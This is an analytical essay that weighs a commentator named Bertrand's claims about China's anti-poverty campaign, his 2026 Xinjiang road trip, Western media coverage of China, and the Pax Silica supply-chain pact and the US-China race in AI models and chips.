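Bertrand argues that China ended extreme poverty with a kind of state campaign that Western governments will not attempt, that most of what Westerners believe about Xinjiang is wrong, and that the United States keeps its partners dependent on American technology. He is most convincing on poverty, because even his critics accept that it fell enormously, and least convincing on Xinjiang, where a road trip in 2026 could not test the most serious accusations.

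### Poverty

In *How China Defeated Poverty*, a spring 2022 essay in American Affairs, Bertrand writes that 770 million Chinese people, or 80% of the population, lived in extreme poverty in 1978. Economic growth of 9.5% a year had helped cut that to about 100 million by 2014, when Xi Jinping launched a campaign to help those still poor. Xi declared "a comprehensive victory" in February 2021.

The campaign began with a list of poor households. To compile it, the Communist Party sent 800,000 officials to survey households across the country in 2014, and more than two million officials checked the results in 2015. Three million officials then went to live in poor villages, typically for one to three years, and each took charge of a handful of households. To come off the list, a family had to have a minimum income, as well as enough food and clothing, basic medical care, nine years of free schooling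 for its children, and a safe home with water and electricity.

Officials could help a village by financing local businesses, improving its schools, paying residents to look after forests, or giving them welfare and health insurance. If a village was too remote for roads, they moved the people to new housing. About 9.6 million people moved, roughly one in ten of those on the list. Bertrand accepts that officials made mistakes and that leaving an ancestral home must have been hard for some. But he argues that staying would often have condemned the children to poverty too, so outsiders should at least see a moral dilemma.

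Bertrand argues that market economies can't eliminate extreme poverty by themselves. China still had 7% of its people in extreme poverty after 35 years of market reforms. He puts "deep poverty" in the United States at about 6% and "great poverty" in France at about 3%, despite France's generous welfare state. He concludes that only "heavy-handed policies" like China's are likely to eliminate such poverty, and that Westerners who ask how much these policies restrict freedom should also ask how much poverty comes with their own.

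Bertrand was comparing poverty lines set at very different levels, as in the Zenz debate a year later. Very few French people live on as little as the poorest Chinese villagers did in 2014, and France achieved that without sending officials to live in villages as China did.

China's own poverty line was 2,300 yuan a year at 2010 prices, or about $2.30 a day after adjusting for the cost of living. That was above the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, then $1.90, but less than half its $5.50 line for countries at China's level of income. The official count also covered only rural people. In May 2020 Li Keqiang, then premier, said that 600 million Chinese people had incomes of about 1,000 yuan a month, which is roughly three times the official poverty line but still very little to live on in a Chinese city. China had good grounds to say that it had almost ended extreme rural poverty, but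 the essay's title goes further than that.

The deadline is another reason for caution, because it gave local officials a strong incentive to report success on time. The cover of *Reflections on Poverty Reduction in China*, an independent report with Swiss funding by the economist Bill Bikales (2021), has a photograph of a countdown clock that hung in the lobby of the government's poverty office in 2019. The clock showed 576 days left until "poverty eradication".

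Bertrand relies heavily on those officials' results. Nine of his 34 notes cite the same government white paper, and he seems to have misread at least one of its figures. He writes that a training programme "added" 17 million rural teachers. China had only about 18 million full-time teachers of all kinds in 2020, so the programme almost certainly trained 17 million existing teachers.

Economic growth accounts for most of the decline in China's extreme poverty. By Bertrand's figures, 670 million of the 770 million people who escaped it did so before the campaign began, an average of about 19 million a year. During the campaign the average was about 15 million a year, and some of those people would have escaped anyway because the economy was still growing. The slower pace doesn't mean that the campaign failed, because the last 100 million were probably the hardest to help, as Bertrand says.

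Some historians would give the government even less credit. Paul Jacob, in *Out of Poverty*, quotes Frank Dikötter, a Dutch historian of modern China, dismissing the usual claim that 800 or 900 million people were lifted out of poverty as "all propaganda". Dikötter thinks people in the countryside lifted themselves out. Bertrand's account of the years after 1978 is closer to this view than it may seem, because he says that China mainly removed barriers that had stopped people from enriching themselves. He says much less about who created them. He credits Mao Zedong with raising literacy and life expectancy, but does not mention the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward and killed tens of millions of people.

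The essay also makes the campaign look more expensive than it was. About two-thirds of the ¥14 trillion that Bertrand says China spent was loans, which borrowers are supposed to repay. Direct government investment was ¥1.6 trillion, or about ¥16,000 ($2,500) for each person on the list. That is a little less than three years of the allowance China pays its poorest rural residents.

### Xinjiang

In the summer of 2026 Bertrand drove a rented motorhome nearly 6,000 kilometres around Xinjiang in five weeks, then spent ten days in Urumqi, the regional capital. In "The most lied-about place on earth", his essay about the trip, he writes that he had no guide or minder, told nobody his route in advance and met hundreds of people. He says that people on any Western street associate Xinjiang with "concentration camps, forced labor, and genocide". He expected a wide gap between this reputation and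 the place itself, and found an even wider one.

Bertrand's general rule is that extreme opinions about distant places, favourable or hostile, rarely survive a visit. The rule is sensible, but it also gives reason to doubt Voltaire, who never went to China and whom Bertrand quotes in his poverty essay calling the Chinese "the wisest and best governed people in the world".

The accusations about Xinjiang rest mostly on evidence that a traveller would not come across. For its August 2022 assessment, the UN human rights office interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge and studied official documents, statistics and satellite images. It concluded that China had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities on a large scale, and that this might amount to crimes against humanity.

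The assessment did not accuse China of genocide. China Law & Policy, a website on Chinese law, criticised this omission, arguing that the government was preventing Uyghur births and had placed more than 800,000 Uyghur children in state boarding schools. But it praised the UN office for completely rejecting China's claim that national security required its policies. Dilnur Reyhan, a Uyghur academic, published *Le Génocide ouïghour* in France in 2026, but even she expects official recognition to be harder to win than it was for the Rohingya of Myanmar, according to Radio Prague International's *Pour les Ouïghours, la reconnaissance du génocide sera plus compliquée que pour les Rohingyas* (2026). Even if Bertrand is right that "genocide" is the wrong word, he could still be wrong about mass detention.

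He also visited years after the mass detentions began, around 2017. In December 2019 the Chinese government said that everyone in its "vocational training centres" had left. Whether or not that was true, a visitor in 2026 would not expect to see an operating camp from the road. ChinaFile's *Investing in Tourism in Xinjiang, Beijing Seeks New Ways to Control the Region's Culture* (2023) reported that the local government in one county that had run several camps had since commissioned new buildings for tourists.

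Talking to hundreds of people helps only if they can speak freely. Joanne Smith Finley, a British scholar of the Uyghurs, visited Urumqi in 2018 and found that almost none of her old Uyghur friends would meet her, because contact with foreigners could get them interned. She saw one, a street trader, for three minutes. Conditions may well have eased since then, and Bertrand's many conversations suggest that people are less afraid of being seen with a foreigner, but they would still have good reason to avoid discussing the camps with a stranger. He also probably spoke to most of them in Chinese, which many older rural Uyghurs do not speak well.

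His meetings in Urumqi have a different problem, which is that the people he met could hardly have told him that their government had committed crimes in Xinjiang, though they may know the region very well. He met professors, journalists, businesspeople, officials and staff of the Bingtuan, a huge state organisation that runs farms, companies and whole towns there. A photograph in Beijing Review's *A month in motion* (2026) shows him talking with a member of China's national political advisory body and a reporter from the state magazine that interviewed him.

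In that interview, Bertrand is reliable on what he could see for himself. He had not expected so many ethnic groups, and described Mongols in the mountains, Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and Tajiks in the valleys, and Uyghurs in the desert oases. He praised the roads and the belt of greenery that China has planted around the Taklamakan Desert. He also found "more freedom in China" than in France in one respect, because he could park a motorhome almost anywhere and sleep in it. He had that freedom as a foreign tourist, while many Uyghurs lost even the means to leave the country after 2016, when the authorities in Xinjiang began collecting residents' passports.

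Gabriel (2026), in *"Seeing for myself" in Xinjiang*, describes a similar trip more sceptically. Gabriel spent two weeks there that September, travelling by train through Kashgar, Yarkand, Khargilik and Hotan, in the area where most Uyghurs live and the crackdown was most severe. Like Bertrand, Gabriel thinks independent travel is worthwhile, and contrasts it with the tours the Chinese government organises for foreign influencers. But Gabriel warns that a short trip has limits, "especially in a place as controlled as Xinjiang".

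Bertrand stayed three times as long as Gabriel and covered far more ground. But Gabriel had been to Xinjiang before, in 2004 and 2016, and could compare Kashgar before and after the crackdown. Bertrand does not mention an earlier visit. His trip was enough to disprove the claim that "foreigners can go nowhere without a minder", but to learn what happened to people who disappeared in 2017, an investigator needs records and relatives who are free to talk.

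Travellers' accounts like his are useful to Chinese state media. Alpermann and Malzer (2023) studied the YouTube channels of CGTN and Xinhua and found that they responded to growing international pressure over Xinjiang by posting more videos and new counternarratives. That helps explain why editors in Beijing liked Bertrand's trip, but it has no bearing on whether he described it accurately.

### Multipolarity and the Western press

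Bertrand's view of world politics starts with national independence, and he cited Charles de Gaulle on the subject in the Zenz debate. As president of France, de Gaulle built nuclear weapons, recognised communist China in 1964 and withdrew French forces from NATO's joint command in 1966. But he kept France in the alliance itself, so he did not think independence ruled out having allies.

A country like France has more room for independence in a multipolar world, where several strong states share power and none dominates. It can bargain with all of them instead of relying on one. Multipolarity is less attractive for a small country next to a powerful one. Estonia, for example, has no nuclear weapons and borders Russia, so it has good reason to want a dominant ally.

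In *Are Western media turning China-friendly?*, Bertrand (2025) argues that Western coverage of China is becoming less negative. He attributes the change to "the structural logic of multipolarity" and predicts that it will last. He cites a Chinese analyst's comparison of major Western outlets, which found that nearly 70% of stories about China's economy, technology or environment were negative in 2019, but only about 40% were in 2025. His other examples include an issue of The Economist headlined "Why China is winning the trade war" and a BBC video that called Xinjiang's winter scenery "magnificent".

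The figures may be right, but they don't show why the tone changed. Chinese companies had more successes in 2025 than in 2019, especially in electric cars and artificial intelligence, so an unbiased newspaper would also have printed more positive stories. A better test would be how newspapers cover a bad year for the Chinese economy. If Bertrand is right, their coverage should still be friendlier than it was for equally bad news in the past.

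The comparison also leaves out politics and human rights, where he objects most to Western coverage. His examples are mixed. The Economist can say that China is winning a trade war without being friendly to China, and the BBC posted the Xinjiang video on its Chinese-language account, which is not aimed at its home audience.

Others who defend China have not noticed much improvement in Western coverage. In March 2026 the Financial Times published William Langley's article "China said it ended poverty. Did it?" Huang (2026), an economist who comments for CGTN, called the article a recent example of Western media playing down China. By August Bertrand was complaining again, writing that the West had "a strong tendency to manufacture stories" about its adversaries.

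His own remedy is to read what Chinese leaders say, as he did in his 2026 review of Xi's *The Governance of China*. A leader's collected speeches are a good guide to what a government wants and how it wishes to appear, but checking the government's results takes reporters who are willing to write negative stories.

### Pax Silica and the AI race

In June 2026 Bertrand wrote about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on the supply chains behind artificial intelligence, from minerals to computer chips. He writes that countries that join align their supply chains with Washington and exclude China, and in return get access to American technology. In *The Pax Silica Con*, Bertrand (2026) argues that the agreement keeps America's partners dependent and unable to build technology of their own, though it "sells itself as a wall against China".

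He compares the members to Rome's client kings, who gave loyalty and resources for a place in Rome's network. He says this reward was circular, because the network consisted only of the clients who had already joined. He also quotes Jacob Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica, who expects whoever controls "compute and the minerals that feed it" to run the 21st century. Helberg's statement is strong evidence for Bertrand's view that the United States wants power from the arrangement.

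The Roman comparison fits the members less well. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign. Japanese companies make materials and machines that chip factories everywhere need, and South Korean companies make most of the advanced memory that AI chips use. Members like these make the network valuable, and they can bargain with Washington in a way that a client king could not. Bertrand's comparison to a cage also omits one of their reasons to join. China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, in 2025, so staying outside would leave them exposed to pressure from Beijing.

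Even supporters were unsure that Pax Silica would have much effect. RealClearWorld's *Pax Silica Can Reshape Supply Chains for Greater Security* (2025) questioned whether it would become "another well-intentioned declaration". If it does, it will constrain little. Bertrand's broader worry about where such policies lead has more support. In November 2026, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan published an essay in Foreign Affairs whose subtitle warns that the search for economic security "will end in geopolitical calamity".

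Pax Silica's members can also get AI models from outside the group. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable computers can run or adapt them. In mid-2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a 167-gigabyte open-weight model that Willison, a programmer who follows new models closely, thought might offer the best value available. It costs $0.14 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a user sends and $0.27 per million it produces. A ministry in Seoul or Paris could download the model and run it without sending any data to China or the United States.

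Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give their models away. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* points out that they lack the computing power to serve the whole world and that many customers cannot legally send certain data to Chinese servers. By that essay's reasoning, publishing the models lets the Chinese companies reach those customers anyway and undercuts the product that American companies sell.

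American companies still have the strongest models in late 2026, but their lead is now small enough that other countries have a choice. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts Chinese models at 90% of the capabilities of an American one, at lower prices. Similarly, *Analyses / Geopolitical Observatory of Digital and Emerging Technologies*, from the French institute IRIS, says that the United States "still leads to some extent" while Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 rival its performance at a fraction of the cost.

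Chips are a better example of the dependence Bertrand describes. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that restrictions on chip sales might be speeding up China's progress, because they pushed its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. The next day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) said it was shortsighted to see the controls as futile.

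Both sides could point to how DeepSeek trained its V3 model. The company did a great deal with limited hardware, but it relied on American chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. Training used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that comes to the widely quoted $5.576 million, which excludes earlier research and experiments.

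A country that wants to build its own models therefore still needs advanced chips, and Washington has some control over many of them. If it runs a Chinese model instead, it depends on a Chinese company for the next version, though it can keep the one it has already downloaded. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open vs. closed* (2026), an opinion piece, suggests that leading American companies could reduce both kinds of dependence by publishing competitive open-weight models too.
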